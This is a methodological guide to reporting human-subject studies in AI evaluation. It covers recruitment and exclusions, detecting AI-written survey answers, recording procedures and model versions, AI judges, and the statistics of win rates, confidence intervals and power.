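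Both methods assume that the older people in the sample resemble older people outside it. A 70-year-old who takes online surveys for money is probably more comfortable with chatbots than most people of that age, and weighting by age can't correct for this. A paper should therefore never call its sample "representative" without naming the variables on which it matches the population. Kirk and colleagues say that their British and American samples matched simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but that some skew remained. Authors should also fix the weights in the preregistration or report both weighted and unweighted results.

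### Counting people from recruitment to analysis

CONSORT's flow diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed for eligibility, assigned to each group, followed up and analysed, with the reasons for losses at each step. If every participant sees both models, there is only one group to follow, and a short table works as well as a diagram. For the invented study, it might look like this:

| Stage | Lost | Remaining |
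|---|---|---|
| Opened the study | | 318 |
| Declined consent or left before the first comparison | 21 | 297 |
| Left before finishing | 26 | 271 |
| Failed both attention checks | 22 | 249 |
| Finished in under four minutes | 9 | 240 |

The main benefit of such a table is that the numbers have to add up. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale paper has no such table, and its numbers are inconsistent. Hegemann and colleagues recruited 673 people for their first sample. The abstract reports that 607 users rated the scenarios, but the section on participants reports that 601 passed the checks and finished. The researchers then removed 88 responses and kept 518, which implies that they started with 606. The paper gives the 88 as 14.5% of the total, which fits 606 or 607 but not 601. In the second sample, 296 people passed, but the exclusions imply a starting total of 300.

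These gaps are small, at about 1% of each sample, and couldn't plausibly change the conclusions. They are noticeable only because Hegemann and colleagues describe their exclusion rules in more detail than most authors do. The cause is probably mundane, such as a few people who finished the questionnaire but whom the platform recorded differently. A flow diagram would have explained the mismatch. More importantly, the paper gives the age and gender of its seven expert reviewers, but not of the hundreds of users whose answers shaped the scale.

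AI researchers already keep this kind of record for literature reviews, and keeping one for participants takes no more effort. Munir and colleagues, for example, show how they narrowed 30,897 papers to 3,043, then 489, then 346.

### Careless answers and biased exclusions

Online data always includes some careless answers. Researchers usually try to catch them by adding attention checks (such as "select 'disagree' for this item"), setting minimum completion times, and looking for long runs of identical answers. These checks are worth having, but they also exclude some people who were trying. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik points out that anyone can have a momentary lapse, which doesn't make the rest of their data poor.

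Exclusions bias a result when the people removed would have answered differently from those who remain. A strict time limit removes slow readers, and a check with complicated wording may remove people with less education or a different first language. If the 31 people the invented laboratory excluded had chosen B only 40% of the time, the result with everyone included would be 54.2% instead of 56%. Neither figure is automatically right, so the paper should give both. In a trial with separate groups, it should also report exclusions for each group, because a tedious treatment can drive impatient people out of one group and make the groups no longer comparable.

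Some bad data comes from people who are not who they claim to be. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, asked MTurk respondents with a history of poor answers to name everyday objects in pictures. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 96% of them used the Indian-English names (for example, "brinjal" rather than "eggplant"), and video interviews confirmed that such respondents were real people abroad. Their answers could skew a study about "American values" more than random clicking would, because random clicking favours neither model.

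### Answers written by AI

A participant may ask a chatbot to polish or write an answer, or hand the whole survey to an AI agent that operates the browser. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, treat these as two ends of a continuum. They also describe an indirect effect, in which people behave differently because they suspect AI is involved in the study.

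Full automation is clearly possible. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks over 6,000 trials. How often it happens is a separate question, and the three most useful measurements differ a lot:

- In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk.
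- A study posted in April 2026 flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes, Prolific paid for the study and owns the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests. The share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, with five other platforms in between.

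The measurements differ partly because Xu and Malkin looked for any AI help with written answers, while Zhang and colleagues looked mainly for agents. All three agree that MTurk was by far the worst source, which now matters for interpreting old data rather than for choosing a platform. For current platforms, Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence because they also gave the tests to 211 people in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed, so Prolific's 6% failure rate is not far above the rate for known humans. Testing people in person also showed which tests to discard, because more than 16% of them failed certain tests.

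The problem is not under control. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected, although it was slow and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. That cost will probably fall. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors easily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that play a consistent character. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

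AI answers can also change what a study finds. In Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, suspected AI users answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else, and were more comfortable being filmed in private places such as bedrooms. They also did worse on a reading check that chatbots pass easily (67% correct, compared with 91% for everyone else), so some were probably clicking at random through the multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. MTurk respondents found it far more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses. This was the question most likely to be affected, so the distortion may be smaller elsewhere.

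Studies that ask people to choose between A and B are particularly vulnerable to participants using AI agents, because a click leaves no text to examine. If participants hand the task to agents, the laboratory will publish language models' preferences as human values.

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked, but they had flagged only four of 50 without the request, so the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk backfired, and 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. It is more reliable to record typing and pasting, include more than one kind of test, and try the tests on people known to be human.

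Researchers don't yet handle suspected AI answers consistently. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers and 14% kept them without special treatment. Authors should report their rule for handling suspected AI answers, how many participants it affected, and the results with and without those participants. But publishing the tests used to detect AI answers helps future AI agents evade them. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests between studies, which lets authors describe the old ones fully once data collection is over.

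### Consent, pay and ethics review

Whether annotators count as research participants depends largely on what the researchers are studying. McKee draws on the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, which concerns systematic investigations meant to produce generalisable knowledge. Bo and colleagues and Hawkins and Mittelstadt both distinguish work that supplies input to a model ("data enrichment") from studies of the workers themselves. By that distinction, someone who draws boxes around cars in photographs isn't a participant. But if a paper concludes that people prefer one option to another, its finding is about the annotators' preferences, and it's hard to see how they could not be participants.

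ICLR's code of ethics explicitly includes annotators among human subjects, but the ACL's checklist does not. Authors can avoid most of this dispute by reporting the same facts whether or not annotators count as human subjects.

The strongest evidence that asking for these facts makes a difference comes from NeurIPS, which began asking papers to report hourly pay in its 2021 checklist. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that the share of crowdsourcing papers disclosing pay rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021. The checklist also covered ethics review, but disclosure of it hardly changed (18% to 19%). The samples were small (34 and 48 papers). McKee found a much higher rate of ethics review disclosure, 54%, in NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, probably in part because McKee included studies that didn't use crowdsourcing.

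Authors should report how much they paid participants and the median completion time, so readers can calculate the hourly rate. Hegemann and colleagues paid £2.25 for a median of 12 minutes in their first study and 9 minutes in their second, or £11.25 and £15 an hour. They paid £0.75 for a later questionnaire that took about 5 minutes, or £9 an hour. Readers could not have seen this variation from a statement such as "we paid a fair wage". Authors should also say whether they paid people whom they excluded. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including suspected AI users. This is the fairest policy when tests make mistakes, since a 2.4% error rate would mean wrongly accusing about six of 240 honest participants.

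Consent forms should describe both the task and what the researchers will do with the data. McKee observes that many people may not want to help develop new AI systems. Ali and colleagues told participants that their answers would help train language models, and any laboratory that might reuse its ratings for training should do the same. If the study records keystrokes to detect AI use, the form should mention that too.

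Ethics review inside companies needs more explanation than university review. The Common Rule mainly binds research that the US government funds or conducts, so a company that pays for its own study may have no legal duty to consult an ethics board. McKee also warns that commercial interests can conflict with participants' interests, and that companies have far more money and legal knowledge than the people they study. Readers therefore learn little from "Our internal team approved the study." Researchers should report whether the reviewers were independent of the product and research teams, and whether they approved the study, exempted it or decided that it wasn't human-subject research. Kirk and colleagues, whose project had a grant from Meta and authors from several AI companies, set a good example by specifying that University of Oxford researchers led the ethics approval, data collection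 and analysis.

### What to report about participants

- The target population, and any important part of it that the recruitment method couldn't reach.
- The source of participants, with the platform or employer, dates, eligibility rules and filters.
- Any quotas or weights, the variables and population figures behind them, and the unweighted result.
- The number of people at each stage from first contact to analysis, with reasons for every loss, separately for each group in a trial.
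- Country of residence, language, age, gender and education, plus the attitudes and experience most relevant to the prompts.
- The size of any differences between groups, and the number of people in each.
- Every attention check and exclusion rule, and the main result with everyone included.
- The tests for AI-written answers, their error rate among known humans if available, and the number of people flagged.
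- What participants agreed to, including any use of their answers to train models.
- The amount paid, the median completion time, and whether excluded people received the money.
- The name of the ethics board, its decision, and its independence from the research team, or a statement that no review took place.

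## Recording the procedure and the AI system

To repeat a study, a laboratory needs to know what participants read and did, and which AI system produced the text they saw. Two laboratories that recruit the same kinds of people can still get different results if they ask different questions, display the responses differently or use different versions of the model.

### Instructions and training

The wording of a question can change which response participants rank first. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 49 people in advice-giving jobs, such as teachers and counsellors, ranked four pieces of advice on self-discipline. They ranked Reddit comments revised by a language model first for overall effectiveness. When they ranked the same advice by its likely benefit over the next few months, those comments came third and a revised version of GPT-4o's advice came first.

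The question about long-term benefit came second, so part of the change could come from participants thinking about the advice for longer. Length may also have influenced the rankings. The Reddit comments that did best overall averaged 317 words after revision, while a version kept closer to the original length averaged 120 words and came last on both questions. Readers can weigh these explanations because Kumar and colleagues published the wording, the order of the tasks and these lengths.

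Two wordings with the same meaning can lead to different answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1981 finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". People also change their answers when the wording stays the same, so a laboratory that tests the effect of wording should repeat some questions unchanged for comparison.

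Training participants also changes their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle earns points on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some participants, chosen at random, learned to judge a route by the points it earned, and others by how far it fell short of the best possible play. With ten people in each group, both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than an untrained group did. In a separate experiment with 124 people, displaying the relevant score shifted preferences even though nobody told participants to use it. Rewording the question shifted preferences less reliably.

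Such training may be useful when an algorithm assumes that people judge in a particular way. But if a paper claims to show what people prefer, readers need to know what the researchers taught the raters to prefer. The paper should include the full instructions, every definition and worked example, and any feedback that raters received. Even ordinary words need definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

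*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* sets a good example by printing its exact instructions, which told annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. It also reports that the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so readers can consider whether fatigue or practice affected the answers. Many papers omit even the questions. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus et al., 2023) cites a review whose authors examined six years of conference papers and couldn't find the text of most questionnaires.

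Payment rules belong with the instructions because they show participants what counts as a good answer. A bonus for matching the majority, for example, would encourage people to guess what others prefer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people check an AI system's answers, reports a change in incentives between two waves of recruitment as a deviation from the preregistration.

### Display, order and blinding

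Human raters sometimes favour the response in a particular position on the screen, though usually only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preferences between AI responses, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%. The paper suggests that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A record of which model's response appeared in which position would help distinguish between these explanations.

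A slight tendency to favour one side of the screen can change a close result. Suppose a tenth of the participants in the invented study always click left and the rest have no preference. B then wins 55% of comparisons if it is always on the left, but 50% if the software randomises the sides. Laboratories can also repeat some pairs with the sides swapped to check for this bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI evaluators in several languages, did this for 10% of pairs and found that people kept the same verdict over 90% of the time on average.

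The paper should include screenshots and report any time limits, whether participants could return to an earlier screen, and whether the text appeared all at once or word by word. The way text appears can itself be an experimental treatment. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) tested five ways of displaying AI text, and used fixed texts so that differences in content couldn't explain the results.

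*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording the software used for random assignment, the random seed, the ratio between groups, when assignment happened, who carried it out, and how the researchers concealed upcoming assignments. If staff can predict the next assignment, they may steer a promising participant into the AI group. When every participant sees both models, the record should include how the software chose each person's prompts, their order, and the side on which each model appeared.

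The word "blinded" is informative only if the report says who was blinded. Participants, the staff who deal with them, graders and analysts may each know which condition is which. Hiding labels may also fail, since people can recognise a model's style. In a study with 161 raters, Kumar and colleagues hid the sources and asked at the end which responses came from AI. Raters flagged about one in five human comments as AI but flagged the AI responses far more often, so the blinding was only partial. In a trial of access to AI, participants know whether they have it. Those without it may give up or try harder to compensate, which makes it more important to blind the graders.

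### The AI system

Feuerriegel and colleagues, who developed GUIDE-LLM, note that a product name such as "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Open models with the same version number also come in different sizes. A paper should therefore give the provider, the exact identifier, and the model's size if it comes in more than one.

The same version of a model can behave differently on a company's website and through its API, the interface that lets other software call the model. The website may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), safety filters or memory of earlier conversations. Results obtained through the API without a system prompt may therefore apply less well to the website that most people use. If the researchers wrote a system prompt, they should publish all of it.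 They should also say whether the model could search the web, run code or read files, and whether its memory was empty when each participant started.

Reports should state the actual value of each setting, because "default settings" can change. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that output can still vary because of the hardware. Computers round numbers during calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference may change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word can then differ. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let researchers set the temperature.

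Researchers should save every output with its date, since no list of settings is guaranteed to recreate it. If participants see only one stored response per prompt, as in the invented study, they are also judging those particular responses. B might do better or worse with another set. Generating several responses per prompt and showing them to different people would show how much the results depend on which responses were used.

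Some studies need more than one such record. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values in social media posts. They then reordered participants' feeds to suit their values and tested whether participants could tell the new feed from the original. The labelling model determined what participants saw, so its version and prompt are part of the treatment, just as a chatbot's would be.

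### Outside AI use, model updates and selected outputs

In a trial of access to AI, people in the comparison group may use AI on their own. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. They told participants not to use outside help, logged when people left the page and saved a snapshot of each answer every minute. In the comparison group, 31% left the page. The snapshots and final answers of 6% contained direct signs of AI use, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, and another 7% left the page and had sudden jumps in word count.

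Cruces and colleagues therefore estimate that 13% of the comparison group used AI. Their method would have missed someone who retyped an answer from a phone, and it might have wrongly flagged someone who pasted in their own draft. In the group with the assistant, 84% used it, so AI use differed between the groups by about 71 percentage points. The trial therefore probably understates the benefit of using AI compared with not using it.

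Participants can also use AI without intending to break the rules. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI, and that participants in longer studies may use AI after hours or share information with one another. Researchers should record which search tools were permitted and whether AI summaries were switched off, and they should include an exit question about outside AI use.

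Researchers also have to report how they handled participants who broke the rules. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on software maintenance, one programmer in the group without AI admitted using it, and the researchers moved that person's solution to the AI group. They disclosed this, and moving one person probably made little difference. But in a randomised trial, people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them, so moving them undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, and any analysis that reclassifies participants should be reported as a secondary result.

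A company may also update the model during the study without telling anyone. If the laboratory assigns people to both groups throughout, the comparison remains fair, but the result becomes an average over two systems. If it tests one group before the update and the other after it, the update could explain the whole difference between the groups. To detect updates, researchers can log the version and time of every response and run the same test prompts several times each day. Fixing the version protects only the group that uses the assigned model. If a much better free chatbot comes out during the study, people in the comparison group may start using it, so the paper should also mention major releases in that period.

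Developers can also bias a comparison by choosing which outputs raters see. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but for each prompt the developer generates four responses from B and compares the best one with A's only response. If participants share the developer's taste, B wins 80% of the time, because each of the five responses is equally likely to be the best and four of them are B's. The paper should state how many responses the researchers generated, how many they showed, and how they chose them. The researchers should also keep the rejected responses. Edits and filters count as selection too. Similarly, the draft form that Bagchi and colleagues propose for robot studies has researchers report whether the robot acted autonomously or a hidden person controlled it.

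### AI judges and simulated participants

Some laboratories have a language model judge the same responses that people judge, or answer a survey as if it were a participant. Papers should report this data separately from the human data, because it measures the behaviour of a model. Adding 10,000 AI verdicts to 2,400 human choices would narrow the confidence interval without providing any more information about people.

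AI judges can be very sensitive to the order in which texts are presented. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The first text received between 11% and 92% of the choices, and in the median run, order decided 40% of the items. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, the first text received 11% of the choices in one and 49% in the other. The problem varies by model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Another favoured it on 17, which could easily be chance.

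A consistent AI judge can still be a poor substitute for people. The AI evaluator in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the human evaluators when the order of the responses changed. But when people considered both responses to be hallucinated, the AI still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

The format of the question can also affect the answer. Judges in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gave different labels when they assessed several criteria together rather than separately. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking simulated participants for an explanation before or after a choice could change the choice, more so for some models than others.

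An AI judge can also agree with people often and still produce a wrong overall result. Suppose each of the 40 prompts in the invented study drew 60 choices. On 28 prompts, 65% of people chose B, and on the other 12, 35% did, so B still received 56% of all choices. An AI judge that always picked the more popular response would agree with 65% of individual choices, whereas two people who judged the same pair would agree only about 54% of the time. The judge would look better than a human annotator, but it would report a 70% win rate for B (28 of 40) because it ignores the minority on every prompt.

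A paper should report win rates from human and AI judgments side by side, along with how often the AI judge agrees with individual people, how often people agree with each other, and which model the AI judge favours when it disagrees with them. The comparison should use items that the researchers didn't use to write the judge's instructions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders and judged over several runs. Cruces and colleagues did much of this when they used a model to grade answers. They averaged ten runs, tried models from other companies, and had two students grade a random 10% of answers without knowing which group had written them. For simulated participants, papers should compare the spread of answers and the differences between groups with those of real participants, since a model can match the average while missing both.

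### Pilot studies

A pilot is a small trial run before the main study. The paper should state who took part, what the researchers changed as a result, whether they had compared the conditions before making those changes, and whether any pilot data entered the main analysis. This can be brief. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries of product reviews, explains in one sentence that pilot testers found fixed combinations of positive and negative material confusing and obviously biased, so the researchers fixed only the order of summary and reviews for each participant.

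Pilots can also shape the result. Cruces and colleagues piloted their tasks to make sure less educated participants would find them challenging without AI. In the main study, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher without AI and 0.14 higher with it. The pilot was sensible, because a study can't measure how much AI narrows a gap if there is no gap. But readers who know the pilot's purpose won't take 0.55 as the typical gap across office tasks.

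### A completed procedure record

The record for the invented study could fit in a short appendix:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which response do you prefer?" Participants had to choose one. |
| Instructions | Full text attached. We told participants to follow their own opinion and did not mention values. |
| Training | One practice comparison, without feedback. |
| Display | Two finished responses side by side on a computer screen. Screenshots attached. |
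| Order | Prompts in random order, with B on the left for five of each person's ten. B won 684 of 1,200 comparisons (57%) on the left and 660 of 1,200 (55%) on the right. |
| Time and incentives | No maximum time. A flat fee with no bonus. |
| Assignment | The survey software drew ten prompts at random for each person on entry. Script and random seed attached. |
| Blinding | Participants saw no model names. The analyst saw only "X" and "Y" until the code was final. The person who generated the responses knew which was which but had no contact with participants. |
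| Models and access | Exact identifiers attached. We used each provider's API, with no system prompt, memory or tools, and a new session for each prompt. |
| Settings | Provider defaults on 1 March 2026, with the values attached. |
| Outputs | One response per prompt from each model. We showed all 80 unedited, including one refusal by A. Average length was 182 words for A and 214 for B. |
| Dates | We generated the responses on 1 March 2026 and collected choices from 9 to 15 March. |
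| AI judge | One model judged each pair ten times in each order and favoured B on 28 of 40 prompts. The 56% does not include its verdicts. Version, prompt and agreement with participants attached. |
| Pilot | Twenty other people in February. Several missed the end of long responses, so we enlarged the text boxes. We did not compare the models. |
| Problems | The timer failed for 12 participants. The list of deviations gives the result without them. |

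## Reporting effect sizes and uncertainty

If the invented laboratory's abstract reported only that "participants significantly preferred B", it would omit the size of the preference and the range of sizes that fit the data, which are the most useful parts of the result for readers choosing between A and B. A result is significant when its p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from an even split as the one observed if people had no overall preference, so it depends on both the size of the preference and the amount of data. With a million independent choices, a win rate of 50.1% would be significant, though nobody using the two models would notice the difference. A win rate of 70% would not be significant with only 20 choices.

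### Four ways to express a win rate

The table expresses B's 56% win rate in four ways. Most statistics software can calculate Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from an even split | 56% − 50% | 6 percentage points | Telling readers what happened |
| Odds | 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.27 | Statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes |
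| Elo difference | 400 × log₁₀(0.56 / 0.44) | 42 points | Ranking several models |
| Standardised difference | √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.56) | 0.21 standard deviations | Comparison with studies that used rating scales |

Odds of 1.27 mean that B won 1.27 times for every win by A. Readers often mistake odds for a ratio of probabilities. The error is small when the win rate is near 50%. But a model that wins 90% of the time has odds of 9, and it wins only 1.8 times as often as it would in an even contest.

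Elo ratings come from chess, and some chatbot leaderboards use them. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The ratings put many models on one scale, even if some pairs were never compared, so a paper with only two models doesn't need them. They also assume that preferences add up. If B is 42 points above A and A is 42 above C, people should prefer B to C about 62% of the time, but their actual preferences may not fit this pattern.

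The standardised difference depends on stronger assumptions. It assumes that the perceived quality of each model's responses follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for A and B, and that participants always pick the response that seems better. Under these assumptions, B wins 56% of the time if its average is 0.21 standard deviations higher. Readers can then compare the result with a difference in ratings, but nobody observed those distributions.

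Researchers disagree about how much standardised measures help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for both the original units and a standardised effect, each with an interval. *Bad Stats*, a web page that Dragicevic (2014) and other human-computer interaction researchers started as a manifesto against significance tests, favours unstandardised effects. The disagreement hardly matters for a pairwise study, because anyone can calculate the other three measures from the win rate. The paper should lead with the win rate and the counts used to calculate it.

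The counts should include ties, because the way researchers handle them can greatly change a result. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, with one story in each pair from a model trained to reason at length before it answers. One of the study's AI judges gave both stories the same score for authenticity in 52 pairs, and favoured the reasoning model in seven of the other eight. The reasoning model's win rate is therefore 88% if the researchers drop the ties and use only those eight pairs, and 55% if they use all 60 and count each tie as half a win.

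The invented study avoided this problem by forcing participants to choose, but anyone who saw no difference and picked at random pulled the win rate towards 50%. If a study allows ties, it is safest to report wins, losses and ties separately and to decide in advance how to combine them.

### Three intervals for the same 56%

The laboratory must also report how precise its 56% is, usually with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a win rate, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance, and its calculation depends on what the laboratory assumes about its 2,400 choices.

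The simplest assumption is that all 2,400 are independent, as if each came from a different person who saw a different prompt. The standard error is then √(0.56 × 0.44 / 2,400), or 1.0 percentage point, and the interval runs from 54.0% to 58.0%.

But each participant made ten choices, and someone who likes B's style will tend to choose B repeatedly. The intraclass correlation for participants is the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between participants. The design effect is the factor by which repeated judgements inflate the variance of the estimate. If the intraclass correlation is 0.10, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.10 = 1.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.9, which raises it to 1.4 percentage points and widens the interval to 53.3% to 58.7%.

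Each prompt also received 60 choices, and B may be better at some prompts than others. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 for prompts adds (60 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95 to the design effect, raising it to 4.85. The standard error is now 2.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 51.6% to 60.4%, more than twice as wide as the first. The 2,400 choices contain about as much information as 495 independent ones.

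A single formula covers all of this:

variance = p(1 − p) × [r₁/P + r₂/I + (1 − r₁ − r₂)/N]

Here p is the win rate, P the number of participants, I the number of prompts and N the number of choices. The intraclass correlations are r₁ for participants and r₂ for prompts. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

To derive the formula, we record each choice as 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins, so a single choice has variance p(1 − p). A share r₁ of this variance comes from differences in people's leanings, a share r₂ comes from differences in how much prompts favour B, and the rest is particular to each choice. Averaging n independent quantities with the same variance divides that variance by n. The study averages over P people, I prompts and N choices, so the first share is divided by P, the second by I and the rest by N. This assumes that each person makes the same number of choices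 and each prompt receives the same number.

For the invented study, the bracketed term is 0.10/240 + 0.05/40 + 0.85/2,400, or about 0.0020. The prompts contribute 62% of that total, even though r₂ is half of r₁, because the study has only 40 prompts.

An intraclass correlation as small as 0.05 for prompts means that B's true win rate has a standard deviation of about 11 points across prompts, so B would win between 45% and 67% of choices on about two-thirds of them. A value of 0.10 for participants implies a standard deviation of about 16 points between people.

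These two values are plausible assumptions. Seven students read all 60 story pairs in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, and by a rough conversion, its results for overall preference imply correlations of 0.06 to 0.15 for readers and 0 to 0.08 for story pairs. Other data can be much more clustered. *Who Gets Named* (2026) analysed 2,400 chatbot responses to 120 prompts and found a correlation within prompts of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. Because those data were not human choices, the result is more a warning about clustering than a benchmark for human-subject experiments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that annotators who help to train models often share an employer, a region and working conditions, which could make their judgements more alike, but that nobody has directly measured the size of this effect.

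The right interval depends on the claim. If the laboratory cares only about these 40 prompts, perhaps because they are the exact questions its product will answer, it can leave out the prompt term and report 53.3% to 58.7%. If it wants to make any claim about user requests in general, it needs the widest interval.

Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI developers' error bars, when they appear at all, almost always show one standard error. For the invented study, such a bar would run from 53.8% to 58.2%. Readers could mistake it for a 95% interval, which would be about twice as wide.

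### Mixed-effects models

Real data are rarely as balanced as the formula assumes. Some participants drop out, and some prompts get more choices than others. A mixed-effects model is the general way to handle this. For pairwise choices, it usually takes this form:

log-odds that participant i chooses B on prompt j = β + uᵢ + vⱼ

β is the overall leaning towards B, uᵢ is participant i's departure from it, and vⱼ is the departure for prompt j. The software assumes that each set of departures follows a normal distribution and estimates how widely each one spreads. Statisticians call the two sets "crossed random effects", because many participants see each prompt and each participant sees many prompts. Researchers can add other terms, such as the side of the screen or the difference in length. They should state whether they report the win rate for a typical participant and prompt, which β gives,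 or the average over all of them, which is slightly closer to 50%.

Including crossed effects for readers and story pairs can overturn a conclusion. In the short-story study, GPT-5 at its automatic reasoning setting won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o. If all the votes were independent, the interval would be about 52% to 68%, and the preference would be significant. With the crossed effects, the interval was 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%, so the preference was not significant.

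An uncertainty estimate that accounts for only one source of repetition isn't enough. The same study also used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time. When the researchers resampled the story pairs but kept the same seven student readers, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of samples. This is good evidence about what those seven students would think of more stories, but it doesn't tell us much about other readers.

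In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations based on real ratings to measure how p-values change when the simulation accounts for the same people rating many items. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In a simulated comparison of two models using 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation ignored these repeated raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them. On a dataset of social media comments, accounting for them raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

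Pandita and colleagues recommend more annotators per item because the usual practice, which they criticise, is three to five. The invented study already has 60 annotators per item, so it needs more prompts instead. Researchers should add annotators or prompts, whichever is scarcer relative to how much it varies.

Studies that collect ratings need a different correction from the one above. If participants rate A's and B's responses to the same prompts, a prompt that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own model comparisons, where the ordinary design effect would have corrected in the wrong direction. A mixed-effects model also handles this, as long as it lets the gap between A and B vary by participant and by prompt.

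A paper should give the number of participants and prompts, the estimated variation for each, and any problems fitting the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends always reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlations, and warns that naive standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more. Small studies often can't estimate the variation well. In six of the 18 models in the short-story study, the estimated variation between story pairs was exactly zero, which the paper discloses.

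### Power and the smallest effect of interest

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if the true effect has a particular size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To calculate power, they need a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. The invented laboratory might decide not to switch to B for a win rate below 55%, so its smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points above 50%.

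With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power). The table shows this effect for several designs, using the same correlations as before. The standard errors assume a win rate of 50%, but this assumption makes almost no difference to the results.

| Participants | Prompts | Choices | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
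|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 40 | 2,400 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 480 | 40 | 4,800 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited | 40 | Unlimited | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 240 | 80 | 2,400 | 1.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 240 | 240 | 2,400 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

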